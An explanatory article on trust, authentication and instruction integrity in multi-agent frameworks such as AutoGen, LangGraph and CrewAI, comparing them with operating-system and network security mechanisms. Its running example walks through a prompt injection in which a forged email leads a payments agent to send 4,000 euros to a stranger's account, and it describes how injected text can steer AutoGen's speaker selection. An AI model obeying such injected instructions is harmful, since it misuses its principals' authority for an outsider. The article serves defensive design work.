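# Trust and instruction integrity in AutoGen, LangGraph, CrewAI and similar agent frameworks

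## What is a security primitive, and why would agents need one?

A security primitive is a basic mechanism on which larger protections are built, such as a way to verify who sent a message or to check whether the sender may order a payment. Operating systems and networked services have long supplied such mechanisms to the programs that run on them. Agent frameworks such as AutoGen, LangGraph and CrewAI are software libraries that run one or more language-model agents and carry messages, state and requests for action between them. Developers use these frameworks to build programs that answer customers' mail, write and run code, or move money, often dividing the work among several agents. Agents, like other programs, need security primitives because someone may send them an instruction without having the right to give it.

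### Agents, tool calls and handoffs

An agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, with instructions, memory and tools. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, breaks the loop into steps. The agent takes in text from its surroundings, forms an intention and issues an action, which the host system permits or denies. The result then joins the text the model reads on the next turn.

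The model produces only text, so it acts through tool calls, which are structured requests for the surrounding program to run a named function with given arguments. To refund a customer, the model might write the name of a refund function followed by an order number, an amount and a destination account. The program reads this request and runs the function. Because the program also holds the password to the payment system, its last chance to reject the request is just before it runs the function.

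In a handoff, one agent passes a task, with its text and context, to another. In a very simple sample that Microsoft (2026) published with version 1.0 of its Agent Framework, one agent writes a marketing sentence and a second agent, instructed to give feedback on the previous message, reviews it. In larger systems, a coordinating agent may divide the job and collect the results, or all the agents may write into one shared conversation.

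Developers split work up this way partly so that each agent can specialize. IBM's *What is AutoGen?* describes a data-retrieval system of six agents, including a planner, a research assistant and a report generator, in which developers can strengthen whichever agent becomes a bottleneck. Developers also divide tools among several agents because one agent can handle only so many well. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) reports that problems begin at about twenty tools and cites benchmarks in which overloaded agents chose the wrong tool up to half the time, though the rate varies with the model and the set of tools. But dividing the tools creates what Shi and colleagues call propagation risk, where a faulty or hostile result from one agent can cascade through the others.

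### AutoGen, LangGraph and CrewAI

Microsoft Research and academic collaborators developed AutoGen, whose agents solve tasks by exchanging messages. According to Microsoft's *AutoGen v0.4*, version 0.4 rebuilt the library around asynchronous messages after users complained about architectural constraints and too few ways to debug and intervene. AutoGen no longer gets new features. Atlan's *What is AutoGen* dates the last feature release, 0.7.5, to 30 September 2025 and the announcement of maintenance mode to 2 October.

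VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern* quotes Microsoft's promise that AutoGen would "continue to receive bug fixes, security patches and stability updates". A later notice at the top of Microsoft's *AutoGen* project page describes the library as "community managed going forward" and sends new users elsewhere. It is now unclear who would fix a security flaw found in AutoGen, which is awkward for companies that still run it.

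Microsoft directs new users to Microsoft Agent Framework, which merges AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, the company's other library for building agents. Microsoft introduced the framework in October 2025 and released version 1.0 on 3 April 2026, with a commitment to long-term support and guides for migrating AutoGen code. *What's new in Microsoft Agent Framework* (Taylor, 2026) announced additions to the framework's memory, user interfaces and ability to continue after interruptions.

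AG2 is a fork of AutoGen, meaning an independent continuation of a copy of its code. AG2's *Beyond AutoGen* presents it as the work of AutoGen's original creators and contributors. The split happened in the autumn of 2024. Saplin's *Microsoft Autogen Has Split in 2... Wait 3... No, 4 Parts* recounts that the departing group kept control of "autogen" and "pyautogen", the names under which Python developers download the library. Microsoft's *Clearing Up AutoGen Fork Confusion* (2024) confirmed that the company had lost administrative access to pyautogen and that nobody at Microsoft was involved in any fork. Anyone who installed pyautogen after the split therefore received AG2's code under AutoGen's old name. A security finding about one of these libraries may not hold for the others.

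LangChain Inc. makes LangGraph. Developers use it to lay out a workflow as a graph, in which the nodes are steps, the edges determine which step comes next, and all the steps share state. Some nodes are ordinary code and others call a model. LangChain describes the library as low-level and does not prescribe agents' prompts or architecture. LangGraph is in very active development, with twelve releases in October and November 2026, the latest on 20 November, according to the release history in LangChain's *langgraph 1.2.24* (2026).

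CrewAI organizes agents like a team at work. According to Winland, Syed and Gutowska's *What is crewAI?*, João Moura created the framework, and its agents form a "crew" whose members delegate tasks and ask one another questions. The developer writes each agent a role, a goal and a backstory in plain language, and can add a manager agent that assigns the work and validates the results. CrewAI's *Fast and Flexible Multi-Agent Automation Framework* also describes "flows", which fix the order of steps in code where a developer wants tighter control. The open-source library is still in development. CrewAI's download page lists version 1.15.37 of its command-line package, and the company sells a commercial suite around the library.

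### One stream of text

All these frameworks rely on language models, so they share a weakness that no coordination style removes. A model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, web pages, tool results and messages from other agents as a single sequence of text. Markers usually show where each part begins, and training inclines models to give some parts more weight than others, but unusual or well-crafted text can overcome this learned tendency. Databases faced a similar problem when attackers typed commands into web forms. The solution was to send commands and data through separate channels so that the database never executes the data, but a language model has only one channel.

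In prompt injection, an attacker places text in an agent's input so that the model treats it as an instruction. The attacker doesn't need access to the agent itself, because a sentence in an email or on a web page is enough if the agent later reads it.

Shi and colleagues argue from the theory of computation that no filter could catch every such attack. Suppose a perfect verifier could determine, for any agent, whether it might take a forbidden action. Now take an agent instructed to simulate an arbitrary program and to delete the system's files if and only if that program stops. To certify this agent, the verifier would have to determine whether the program stops, and no general procedure can do that for all programs. The survey extends the argument to injections using Rice's theorem, under which no algorithm can decide every case of a non-trivial question about what a program does. Whether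 a given input makes an agent depart from its intended behaviour is a question of that kind.

The argument is sound, but it rules out only a filter that works perfectly for every conceivable agent. A filter could still stop most real attacks. The same theorem holds for ordinary software, and operating systems protect files without predicting what a program will do. They block the program when it tries to delete a protected file. The undecidability result therefore counts against judging an agent by its input text, but it still allows a system to check each action when the agent attempts it.

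An access rule that specifies only a tool's name cannot distinguish between safe and harmful uses of that tool. Shi and colleagues give the example of an agent with permission to read email, which could use it to summarize meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. The example supports caution about fixed access rules, but their conclusion that such rules are "structurally incapable" of governing agents is too strong.

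### A refund of 40 euros

A shop might handle refunds with three agents. One reads customers' messages and reports to a coordinator, which instructs a payments agent, the only one of the three that can move money. The shop owes one customer 40 euros, payable to the card used for the purchase. But an email in the thread falsely claims that finance has approved sending 4,000 euros to a different account.

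The mail-reading agent summarizes the thread and reports the approval as a fact. The coordinator sees an approved refund in the report and instructs the payments agent to pay 4,000 euros to the new account. The instruction comes from the usual source in the usual form, and it does not mention the email. If the payments agent complies, it becomes what security engineers call a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate authority on the outsider's behalf.

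A single agent doing the whole job might fall for the same email, but it would at least have the email in its context when it made the payment. More generally, Nguyen and colleagues write that when one agent builds the arguments of a tool call from untrusted data and another executes the call, the second lacks the context in which it might have noticed something wrong, and tends to assume that the values are valid. Their catalogue comes from threat modelling, in which a generative model proposed some 1,700 candidate threats and a certified practitioner reviewed them. It shows how such a failure can happen but does not measure how often it does.

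Four terms from computer security help explain what the payments agent would need to avoid its mistake. They involve principals. A principal is any person, program or agent in whose name somebody requests an action.

- Authentication is verifying that a principal is who it claims to be.
- Authorization is deciding whether a given principal may perform a given action.
- Integrity is the property that a message arrives complete and unaltered.
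- Provenance is a record of where a message or instruction came from and through whose hands it passed.

Authenticating the coordinator would not save the shop's money, because the coordinator really did send the instruction. (A name on a message is also not authentication. Microsoft's *autogen_core* documentation shows that the sender in AutoGen's core layer is an optional argument that the calling code fills in.) Checking the integrity of the last message would not help either, because nobody altered it on its way to the payments agent. The shop needed a more demanding property, instruction integrity, which means that what an agent is told to do is what the authorized principal asked for, unaltered and complete. Instruction integrity failed at the first summary, which turned a stranger's claim about finance into a statement that finance had approved the payment.

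With a provenance label tracing the 4,000 euro figure to an incoming email, the program around the payments agent could have treated the figure as a claim to be confirmed, provided some code acted on the label. Authorization could have stopped the payment even without a label, through a rule that a refund may not exceed the sum in the order record and must go back to the original card. This works only if the rule is applied to the actual amount and account, and if nobody can alter the order record by sending an email.

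Such a rule would also block a payment of 4,000 euros that finance had approved. To let genuine exceptions through, the shop needs a form of approval that nobody can fake in an email, such as an entry that only finance staff can make in the accounting system. This approval again depends on authentication, but the principal to authenticate is finance, two steps further back than the agent that sent the message.

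Asking a person to confirm the payment is another safeguard, but its value depends on what the approval screen shows. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the screen may show the first agent's general purpose but not that a second agent calls a payment service. Someone who approves "resolve customer complaint" has not agreed to a payment of 4,000 euros. They add that five agents can turn one operation into five approval requests, and people who get too many requests stop reading them.

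### Three meanings of "missing"

Critics of agent frameworks often say that security checks are missing. "Missing" can mean three different things, and the remedy depends on which one applies.

A framework may lack a check entirely, in which case a developer who wants one must build it or use another product. Or it may include the check but leave it off until a developer turns it on. LangGraph's documentation, for example, lists the ability to pause a run so that a person can inspect or edit the state before it continues. If the developer of a refund system never requests a pause, the system will pay refunds without stopping for review.

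A framework may instead leave the check to the developer and supply only a place to attach it. Version 1.0 of Microsoft Agent Framework, for example, has "middleware hooks", where a developer's code can intercept an agent's actions. Microsoft suggests compliance policies as one use for them. A hook would let the shop compare a refund with the order record, but someone there would still have to write the comparison correctly.

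The boundaries are not always sharp. A pause for approval resembles a hook, because the developer must also decide where to put it. CrewAI is hard to classify for a different reason. It lists governance and security among the features its commercial suite adds to the open-source library, so a mechanism could be part of the company's products but missing from the package most developers would download first.

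## How do operating systems and networked services check who is asking?

The payments agent in the refund example receives a request from another part of the system and must decide whether to carry it out. Computer designers faced this problem as soon as several people's programs ran on one machine. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) is a tutorial that describes the practice of its day, and engineers still use its vocabulary.

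### Least privilege and complete mediation

The tutorial's first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, begins with the example of an airline. A reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list for his own flights. The airline might want to withhold that list from reservation agents, so that a police request for it reaches the right level of management. Even a gullible reservation agent then can't give the list away, because he doesn't have it.

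This is an example of least privilege, the principle that every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. An accident or error then does less harm, and when someone misuses a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to examine. Under this principle, the shop's payments agent could refund orders but could not send money to arbitrary accounts.

Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object against the requester's authority, so the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Saltzer and Schroeder also distrust designs that save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, because the requester may have lost that authority since.

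Under a related principle, fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. This makes mistakes easier to notice. If a programmer makes an error in a rule that grants access, somebody cannot do their work and complains, whereas an error in a rule that forbids access lets people in, and normal use may never reveal it.

Saltzer and Schroeder describe protection as a wall around each object, with a door and a guard who compares something he knows with something the visitor has. The visitor must not be able to tamper with the guard. In the simplest machine they describe, a hardware register holds the range of memory that the current program may use, and the hardware checks every memory reference against it. Only the supervisor, the program in charge of the machine, may load the register. A user program can switch the processor into the supervisor's privileged state, but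 the same instruction transfers control to the supervisor at a fixed entry point, so the user program cannot use those privileges to run its own code.

They offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, since nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws. Penetration exercises on many general-purpose systems had all ended with users getting information they had no right to see.

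### Hardy's compiler

A program that works for two parties at once can pass every check and still do damage. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare had installed a compiler in a directory named SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also wrote statistics on the use of language features to a file called (SYSX)STAT. So that it could write to this file, Tymshare's engineers gave it a "home files license", which allowed it to write to any file in SYSX.

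The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. A user learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system and requested write access. The operating system granted it because the compiler had its license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse file names in other people's directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse names in SYSX, but nobody had thought of that name when the code was written, and a person with legitimate access to SYSX might want a file there. It could refuse only (SYSX)BILL, but then someone would have to revise the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The code that wrote the debugging output was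 correct until the engineers added the license, and to notice the problem they would have had to examine every place where the compiler wrote a file. The rules for opening files also grew until Hardy needed fourteen "ands" and "ors" to write them down.

The problem, he argues, was that the compiler held authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the company that licensed it, and had no way to specify which one it was using. The operating system correctly identified the caller as the compiler, which was allowed to write in SYSX, but the user who had chosen the file was not.

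The engineers then added a system call that let a program "switch hats", opening one file with the user's authority and another with its own. If the compiler had used the user's authority to open the billing file, the request would have correctly failed. But some applications needed more than two sources of authority, and programs also held kinds of authority unrelated to files. Hardy reports that there was no obvious way to generalize the system call to cover these cases.

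The payments agent is in the compiler's position. Whatever the stranger's email asks for, the agent has only the shop's hat to wear.

### Joining the right to the reference

Hardy's solution was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves its presenter may have access to the object named in it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file, and the user would pass it another for the debugging output instead of a file name. The compiler would use the matching capability for each write. A user with no right to write the billing file would have no capability for it, and so could not pass one to the compiler.

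Most systems keep an access control list with each file, recording who may use it. Programs refer to the file by name, and anybody can write down a name, whether or not they may open the file. In a capability system, the reference is also the permission. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) call this property "No Designation Without Authority" in *Capability Myths Demolished*. They argue that the two designs differ in how rights change hands, which a table of who may do what doesn't show because it records rights at a single moment. Textbooks often treat the designs as equivalent because both can describe the same table.

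seL4, a small operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof that its code meets its specification, shows the idea at work. (A kernel is the core of an operating system, with privileged access to the hardware.) According to Heiser (2020), in *The seL4 Microkernel*, a program can act on a system object only by invoking a capability for it. The kernel compares the requested operation with the rights in the capability and aborts the operation if they don't cover it, which is complete mediation in practice. If Alice holds a capability for a file, she can make a second, read-only capability and give that to Bob. Narrowing authority in this way when passing it on is called attenuation. Alice can later destroy Bob's capability and so end his access.

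Miller and colleagues argue that capabilities can be confined and revoked, which critics have long disputed. They point out that Alice can give Bob a capability only if she already has a way to reach him, so a designer can confine authority by leaving out that connection. If she may want to withdraw access later, she can give Bob a forwarder, an object that passes his messages to the real object until she switches it off.

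Heiser goes further and calls the confused deputy unsolvable with access lists. Hardy's hat-switching call did block the attack on the billing file, so Heiser is better read as claiming that access lists offer no general solution. Both men had built capability systems (Hardy's company sold one called KeyKOS). Most computers still use access lists. Hardy himself warned that systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes lost more from the combined disadvantages than they gained.

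For the refund, this design would give the payments agent a reference to a single object instead of the power to pay any account. That object could only return the money for one order to the card used to buy it. The stranger's email could still contain an account number, but the object wouldn't accept one as input, so the agent couldn't send the refund there.

### The caller's identity on one machine

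Linux, Windows and Android rely mainly on access lists, so their checks depend on knowing who made a request. On a single machine, the kernel started every process (running program) and carries the messages between them, so it can identify the sender without the sender having to state its identity.

Processes on Unix-like systems often communicate through a socket, a two-way channel that the kernel maintains. Linux man-pages' *unix(7)* (2026) describes how a server can ask the kernel for the credentials of the process at the other end, which are its process number, user ID and group ID when the connection was set up. The manual page for a similar function, *getpeereid(3)* (2001), calls the mechanism reliable because neither side can influence what its peer sees, except by connecting or listening under a different identity.

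Linux also lets a sender attach credentials to an individual message. The kernel checks them and rejects the message if, for instance, an unprivileged process gives a user ID it does not have. Processes with the right privileges can give other values, so a server that relies on these credentials also relies on every such process on the machine.

Android gives each app its own user ID and carries calls between apps and system services through a kernel driver called Binder. Android Developers' *Binder* describes one function that returns the user ID of the process that sent the current call, and another that returns a "work source", meant to identify the user originally responsible for the call. The page warns that the work source "cannot be trusted" because callers can set it to any value. The sender name in AutoGen's core layer is similar to the work source because the calling code fills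 it in.

A kernel can still record the wrong identity. In *binder*, a proposed one-line change to the Linux driver, Horn (2026) points out that the driver took the sender's user ID from the main thread of the process that had opened the Binder device. The patch would take it from the task making the call. The driver sets the ID in both versions, so the sender cannot choose it.

Programmers can also apply the check in the wrong place. If a service looks up the calling user ID while it is not handling a call, Android returns the service's own ID, which will probably pass any test. Android Developers list a later variant that raises an error instead, which is what Saltzer and Schroeder call a fail-safe default. Services can also deliberately clear the caller's identity partway through a call, so that later checks apply to the service. This is a form of hat-switching, and a service that does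 it before examining the request can become a confused deputy.

The docs.rs documentation for *ConnCredentials*, part of a programming library for sockets, warns that a socket's user and group IDs can mislead if the process at the other end has changed its privileges or transferred the socket to another process. Process IDs are even less reliable, because the system reuses them after a process ends.

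Transferring open connections can also be useful. A Linux process can open a file and pass the open reference to a second process, which can then use the file even if it lacks permission to open it by name. The open reference is therefore close to a capability, within a system based on access lists.

None of these checks identifies anything smaller than a process. If the shop ran all three of its agents inside one process, they would share a user ID, and the kernel could not distinguish the mail reader from the payments agent.

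### Identity between machines

Two services on different machines have no shared kernel to identify each to the other, and whoever controls the network between them may read or alter what they send. Saltzer and Schroeder describe an attack on the passwords of their time, in which an intruder diverts a terminal's connection to his own computer. That computer imitates the real system until the user has typed the password, then breaks off with an unremarkable error message. The attack worked because the password authenticated only the user, not the computer. Their remedy was to give both ends the same secret key. If the two sides could exchange enciphered messages, each knew that the other had the key, which was never sent over the connection.

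Services now use mutual TLS to check each other's identity. In ordinary TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic, only the server proves its identity. In mutual TLS, each side presents a certificate, a signed statement that links a name to a public key. Each then signs part of the opening exchange with the matching private key, which it never sends. The two sides also agree on fresh keys that protect the rest of the conversation from eavesdropping and alteration. Each side learns that the other holds the private key for a certificate from an issuer it accepts, but not what the other may do or who prompted the request. TLS protects messages only while they travel over the connection, so if a coordinator sends the payments agent a summary containing a false sum, TLS delivers it unchanged and doesn't detect the error.

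Somebody still has to issue the certificates and decide which program gets which name. SPIFFE is a set of standards for this, and SPIRE is software that implements it. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) describes them as providing "cryptographic workload identity" with automatic rotation. A workload identity belongs to a running program, not to a person, and looks like a web address, such as spiffe://shop.example/payments. Under SPIRE, a helper program on each machine finds out from the kernel which process is requesting an identity, checks the process's properties against rules that an administrator has registered, and issues a short-lived certificate. The program's settings therefore don't need to contain a long-lived password that an intruder might find.

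The network identity therefore depends on the local one. It proves that a process matched the administrator's description when the helper examined it. An attacker who later takes control of that process can also use its identity until the certificate expires or the administrator stops renewing it.

### Acting for someone else

A service often acts on a user's behalf, and the next service it calls may need to identify both the user and the calling service. OAuth, a widely used standard, lets a person give an application access to part of an account without sharing the password. The application receives a token and sends it with each request. If every service forwarded the same token, the last one in the chain could identify the user but not the programs in between.

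With OAuth token exchange (RFC 8693), a service sends the token it received to an authorization server, often with a token of its own, and gets back a new one for the next service. The new token can name the user as its subject and record the service in a field called "act", short for actor. After a further exchange, the new actor's entry contains the earlier one. If a support clerk starts a refund that goes through a coordinator to a payments agent, the payments agent's token could name the clerk as subject and the payments agent as the current actor, with the coordinator nested inside as the previous actor.

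The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the user, so a receiving service may not find a delegation chain. If there is a chain, only the current actor in it may affect access decisions, and earlier actors are listed only for information. The exchange also doesn't have to narrow authority. Dantuluri and Sundi judge that token exchange fully records delegation but only partially narrows authority.

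The record would not have protected the shop, because it lists only parties that held tokens, and the stranger who wrote the email never held one. A payment of 4,000 euros would still go out, with a correct chain recorded from clerk to coordinator to payments agent.

Ordinary OAuth tokens are also bearer credentials, which means they give their powers to whoever holds them. If a token turns up in a log file, anyone who reads the log can use it until it expires. Two standards tie tokens to their rightful senders:

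- RFC 8705 places a fingerprint of the sender's certificate in the token. The receiving service compares it with the certificate on the mutual TLS connection and refuses a token that arrives over anybody else's.
- RFC 9449, known as DPoP, works without client certificates. The sender signs a small proof for every request with a private key, and the token contains a fingerprint of the matching public key. The proof covers the web address, the type of request and the time.

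Under either standard, a thief who has only the token cannot use it. DPoP's proof does not cover the body of the request, where a refund's amount and destination would normally be, so the service must rely on TLS to keep those unaltered in transit. Binding a token to its sender also does not stop the rightful sender from misusing it. In one of Dantuluri and Sundi's tests of an authorization broker they built, a stolen token still worked for an attacker who could present the victim's workload identity. They reasonably treat this as a stated assumption rather than a flaw, but it means that an attacker who controls an agent from the inside does not need to steal its token.

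### A macaroon for one refund

Attenuation is easy on a single machine, where the kernel guards every capability. Between machines, a token is a string that its holder can copy and edit. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz et al., 2014) introduced a token whose authority any holder can narrow but not widen. The design builds on the web cookie, a string that a site stores in a visitor's browser and recognizes on later visits. The paper describes cookies as simple and easy to adopt, but also easy to steal and broad in the authority they carry. A macaroon is a cookie with a list of restrictions, called caveats.

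The construction uses HMAC, a function that takes a key and a text and produces a short string called a tag. Anyone with the key can recompute the tag, which does not reveal the key. Nobody can feasibly produce the right tag for a new text without the key. Servers had long used HMAC to detect when visitors had edited their cookies. Birgisson and colleagues chained it, using the tag from each step as the key for the next.

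Suppose the payment service has a secret key K, and the shop's order program requests a token for one order. The service chooses an identifier, id, computes the first tag and sends both to the order program. The order program looks up the order, finds that the shop owes the customer 40 euros, and adds two caveats:

- s0 = HMAC(K, id)
- s1 = HMAC(s0, "tool = refund")
- s2 = HMAC(s1, "amount at most 40")

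It then gives the coordinator the identifier, the two caveats in plain text and the last tag, s2, but not s0 or s1.

When a request for money arrives with this macaroon, the payment service starts from K and the identifier, recomputes s0, s1 and s2 in turn, and compares s2 with the tag it received. If they match, it tests each caveat against the request, and a refund of 40 euros passes.

Now suppose the false email convinces the coordinator that it should refund 4,000. If it deletes the second caveat, it has to present s1 as the final tag, but it has only s2 and cannot work back to s1, which was the key used to compute s2. If it changes "40" to "4,000" in the text, it needs the matching tag HMAC(s1, "amount at most 4,000"), which it also cannot compute without s1.

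It can add a third caveat, because for that it needs only s2:

- s3 = HMAC(s2, "amount at most 4,000")

The resulting macaroon is valid but useless for the purpose, because the payment service applies every caveat in the list and the limit of 40 still holds. A sensible third caveat would be "destination = original card". The coordinator could add it before passing the macaroon to the payments agent, without contacting the payment service or the order program.

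The scheme protects the shop only if the limit comes from a trusted source. In this example, ordinary code copied the sum from the order record before any agent read the email. If the order program had given the coordinator s1 and let it fill in the amount, the coordinator might have written "amount at most 4,000", and every tag would still have matched.

Macaroons have other gaps. Anyone who steals a copy can use it within its limits, because macaroons are bearer tokens, as the computer-science blog Hacking, Distributed (2014) notes while recommending them. The caveat "amount at most 40" also allows ten refunds of 40 euros each, unless the payment service records that it has already refunded the order. Finally, the tags do not show who added which caveat, so the payment service could not work out from s3 which agents had handled the token. Dantuluri and Sundi rate macaroons as fully supplying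 a traceable chain of delegation, which is right only insofar as the authority must come from the holder of K.

### What each mechanism supplies

Dantuluri and Sundi checked nine standards and token designs against eight requirements for agent systems and concluded that none covers all eight. They work for a company that sells this kind of protection, and they based their ratings on their own reading of the specifications. Still, the mechanisms clearly serve different purposes.

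| Mechanism | Property it supplies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Unix peer credentials, Binder calling user ID | Authentication of the calling process by the kernel | Which agent inside the process made the request, and for whom |
| Capability | Authorization joined to the reference, with attenuation | Whether the holder uses the right capability for the purpose |
| Mutual TLS | Authentication of both ends and integrity of the traffic between them | What the caller may do, and what happened to the message earlier |
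| SPIFFE workload identity | A short-lived, verifiable name for a running program | Whether an attacker now controls that program |
| OAuth token exchange | A record of the user and of the programs acting for that user | Whether the user wanted this particular action |
| Sender-bound token (RFC 8705, RFC 9449) | Protection against use of a stolen token | Misuse by the rightful holder |
| Macaroon | Attenuation that no later holder can undo | Theft, repeated use, and who added each caveat |

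### The assumption underneath

Any of these properties can show that a request is what the principal wanted only if the receiving program does not mistake data for commands. Hardy's compiler met this condition. It treated file names as data, but used the wrong authority to act on them. With a separate capability for each file, it would use the right one every time, because a programmer had written that choice into the code.

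An agent chooses which capability to use by reading text. If the payments agent held one capability for refunds and another for paying suppliers, a well-written email might lead the model to use the supplier capability for a refund. The kernel would report the correct process, the certificates would be valid, and the capability would be genuine. Dantuluri and Sundi observe that designers of identity infrastructure never planned for a component whose behaviour an outsider can take over this way. Conventional programs also sometimes mistake data for commands, as databases did with text from web forms, but engineers can fix each case as a defect in that program.

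The limits on what a program can access do not depend on the assumption. Heiser gives the example of a user who runs an untrusted program from the internet and gives it capabilities for only one input file and one output file. Even if the program was written to be malicious, it cannot access anything else. A macaroon with a limit of 40 euros would similarly restrict a deceived payments agent, provided the agent had no other way to get the money.

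Some designers of older systems also tried to make restrictions follow the data. Saltzer and Schroeder mention ADEPT, which gave each output file the highest classification among its inputs, so that a summary of a secret document was also secret. Such systems were rare in 1975, and their mechanisms were incomplete. The shop would need the opposite rule, which gives a summary the lowest trust level among its sources. The coordinator's report of an approval would then still carry the low trust level of the stranger's email it was based on.

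## How does an instruction pass between agents in AutoGen, LangGraph and CrewAI?

The coordinator's report could keep the low trust level of the stranger's email only if the framework delivered a label showing the email's origin along with the text. None of the three frameworks does this unless a developer builds it, and they differ in what they deliver instead. Following the 4,000 euro instruction through each one requires knowing who fills in the sender's name, who can put text in front of the payments agent, and what text the agent's model finally receives.

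*LDP* (2026), which proposes a competing message protocol, describes communication in such frameworks as ad hoc, "typically function calls or string passing". This description fits CrewAI well, but AutoGen and LangGraph less well.

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni, 2026) separates the control graph, which lists the permitted delegations and handoffs, from the message graph, which determines who receives each output. The two can differ, so a shop could let only the coordinator hand work to the payments agent while the payments agent still receives text from the mail reader.

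### AutoGen's group chat

Most developers work with AgentChat, AutoGen's upper layer, in which a team of agents holds one conversation. The shop's program starts the conversation by creating a message. Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.messages*, from version 0.4.1, gives every message a "source" field, a string that names the agent that sent it. Whichever code creates the message fills in this field. In an example for version 0.4.2 in Microsoft's *autogen agentchat.agents*, the calling program writes "user" there. If the shop's program passed on customers' emails in the same way, the shop's staff and strangers would both appear as "user".

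Next, the mail reader fetches the email thread with a tool and replies to the team. AutoGen's standard assistant puts its own name on its replies, so the label correctly identifies who posted the text, but not necessarily who wrote it. The assistant's constructor, in Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.agents*, has a setting called `reflect_on_tool_use`, which is off by default. With the setting off, the assistant posts the tool's output instead of using its model to compose an answer after the tool call. The stranger's email would then reach the team word for word as a message from the mail reader.

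Every member of the team receives that message. Microsoft's *autogen_agentchat.teams* describes participants who take turns to "publish a message to all". *Situating AI Agents in their World* (2025), which used AutoGen 0.5.3 as the baseline in a confidentiality experiment, describes the same broadcast in a team where a model picks the speaker. In the AG2 fork's *GroupChat*, a manager also selects an agent, receives its message and sends it to all the others. The payments agent therefore has the false approval in its context before the coordinator sends any message about it.

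A shared thread also weakens the safeguard of having several agents check the same claim. Krishnamaneni calculated how often nine agents voting yes or no would be wrong if they sometimes shared bad evidence. Each agent erred 20 percent of the time in nine cases out of ten, and 90 percent of the time in the tenth, when all nine relied on the same bad evidence. The majority was wrong in 11.75 percent of all cases, but unanimous votes were wrong 24.28 percent of the time. Nine agents with independent errors seldom all agree, so unanimity was often a sign that shared evidence had misled them. These figures come from a formula, not from running agents, and they depend on how misleading the shared evidence is. When the error rate in the bad cases was 80 percent, unanimous votes were wrong only 10 percent of the time, slightly less often than majorities in general.

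### Choosing the next speaker

In one kind of AutoGen team, `SelectorGroupChat`, a model reads the conversation and chooses the next speaker. AutoGen's default prompt describes the task to this model as a role-play game. If the mail reader has posted the stranger's email to the conversation, the model reads that too, so the stranger can influence which agent acts next. A developer can prevent this by using an ordinary function instead of the model to choose the next speaker.

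Another kind of team, Swarm, chooses the next speaker "based on handoff message only", according to Microsoft's *Source code for autogen_agentchat.teams._group_chat._swarm_group_chat*. The developer gives each assistant a list of agents it may hand off to, and AutoGen turns each entry into a tool that the assistant's model can call. If the mail reader's list does not include the payments agent, the mail reader's model has no tool for handing off to that agent.

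That restricts only which agent takes the next turn. A Swarm handoff contains little more than the next agent's name, so the payments agent has to find the amount and the account in the shared conversation, which contains both the coordinator's instruction and the mail reader's version of the email.

### What the payments agent's model reads

Model providers usually accept messages in a few roles. The system or developer role holds instructions, the user role holds requests, the assistant role holds the model's own earlier replies, and the tool role holds tool results. None of these roles is for messages from other agents, so every framework has to fit those messages into one of them.

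In AutoGen, the coordinator's instruction, the mail reader's report and a request from the shop's staff all reach the payments agent's model as user messages. In later releases, AutoGen's client for OpenAI models also sends the sender's name in a separate field by default. Developers have to turn this off for providers that do not support the field. A second option, off by default, adds the name to the message text, as in "Reviewer said:". With both options off, the model receives the user messages without sender names.

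### Agent IDs in AutoGen Core

AgentChat runs on a lower layer, AutoGen Core, which carries messages as program objects. According to Microsoft's reference for this layer, each agent has an ID made of a type and a key, such as payments/default, which serves as its "address". The runtime (the part of the library that delivers messages) uses this ID to route messages, but knowing an ID doesn't prove the identity of whoever knows it.

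An agent can send a message to one address or publish it to a topic. Subscriptions determine which agents receive messages on which topics, and code with access to the runtime can add or remove them. The receiving agent gets the message and a context object with the sender's ID, the topic if there is one, a message ID, a way to cancel, and a flag for direct calls. The context has no field for where the content originally came from, so it would not show that the content came from the stranger's email.

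When an agent sends a message through its own method, the library fills in the agent's ID as the sender. But the agent can also call the runtime's send method, which accepts any sender the calling code supplies. According to the documentation, only the runtime should call an agent's message handler, but ordinary Python code can call it too. A separate function returns another agent's underlying object if that agent is accessible, though Microsoft calls its use "generally discouraged".

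This matters less inside a single process, where all the code belongs to the shop and a model can reach these methods only if one of its tools provides access. A deceived coordinator can put a false sum into a message, but it can't make the message appear to come from someone else. The sender ID therefore remains reliable if the model is prompt-injected, but not if hostile code runs in the same process.

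Core also lets a developer restrict which messages an agent acts on. It selects a handler by the message's type, so the shop could define a refund request that contains an order number and has no field for a bank account. A handler can also check the message and its context, for instance to accept refund requests only from the coordinator's ID. The stranger's email might still cause the coordinator to send a refund request, but the request would have no field for the account number. The developer has to write both the message type and the check, since Dantuluri and Sundi found no built-in authorization in AutoGen 0.7.5.

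### AutoGen's distributed runtime

AutoGen can also run agents in separate processes or on separate machines, a feature that Microsoft's *Distributed Agent Runtime* labels experimental. A host service stays connected to worker programs, which run the agents. Each worker sends the host a list of its agents so that the host can deliver their messages. In Microsoft's example, two workers each run one agent, and both agents subscribe to the default topic, so each receives the messages published there.

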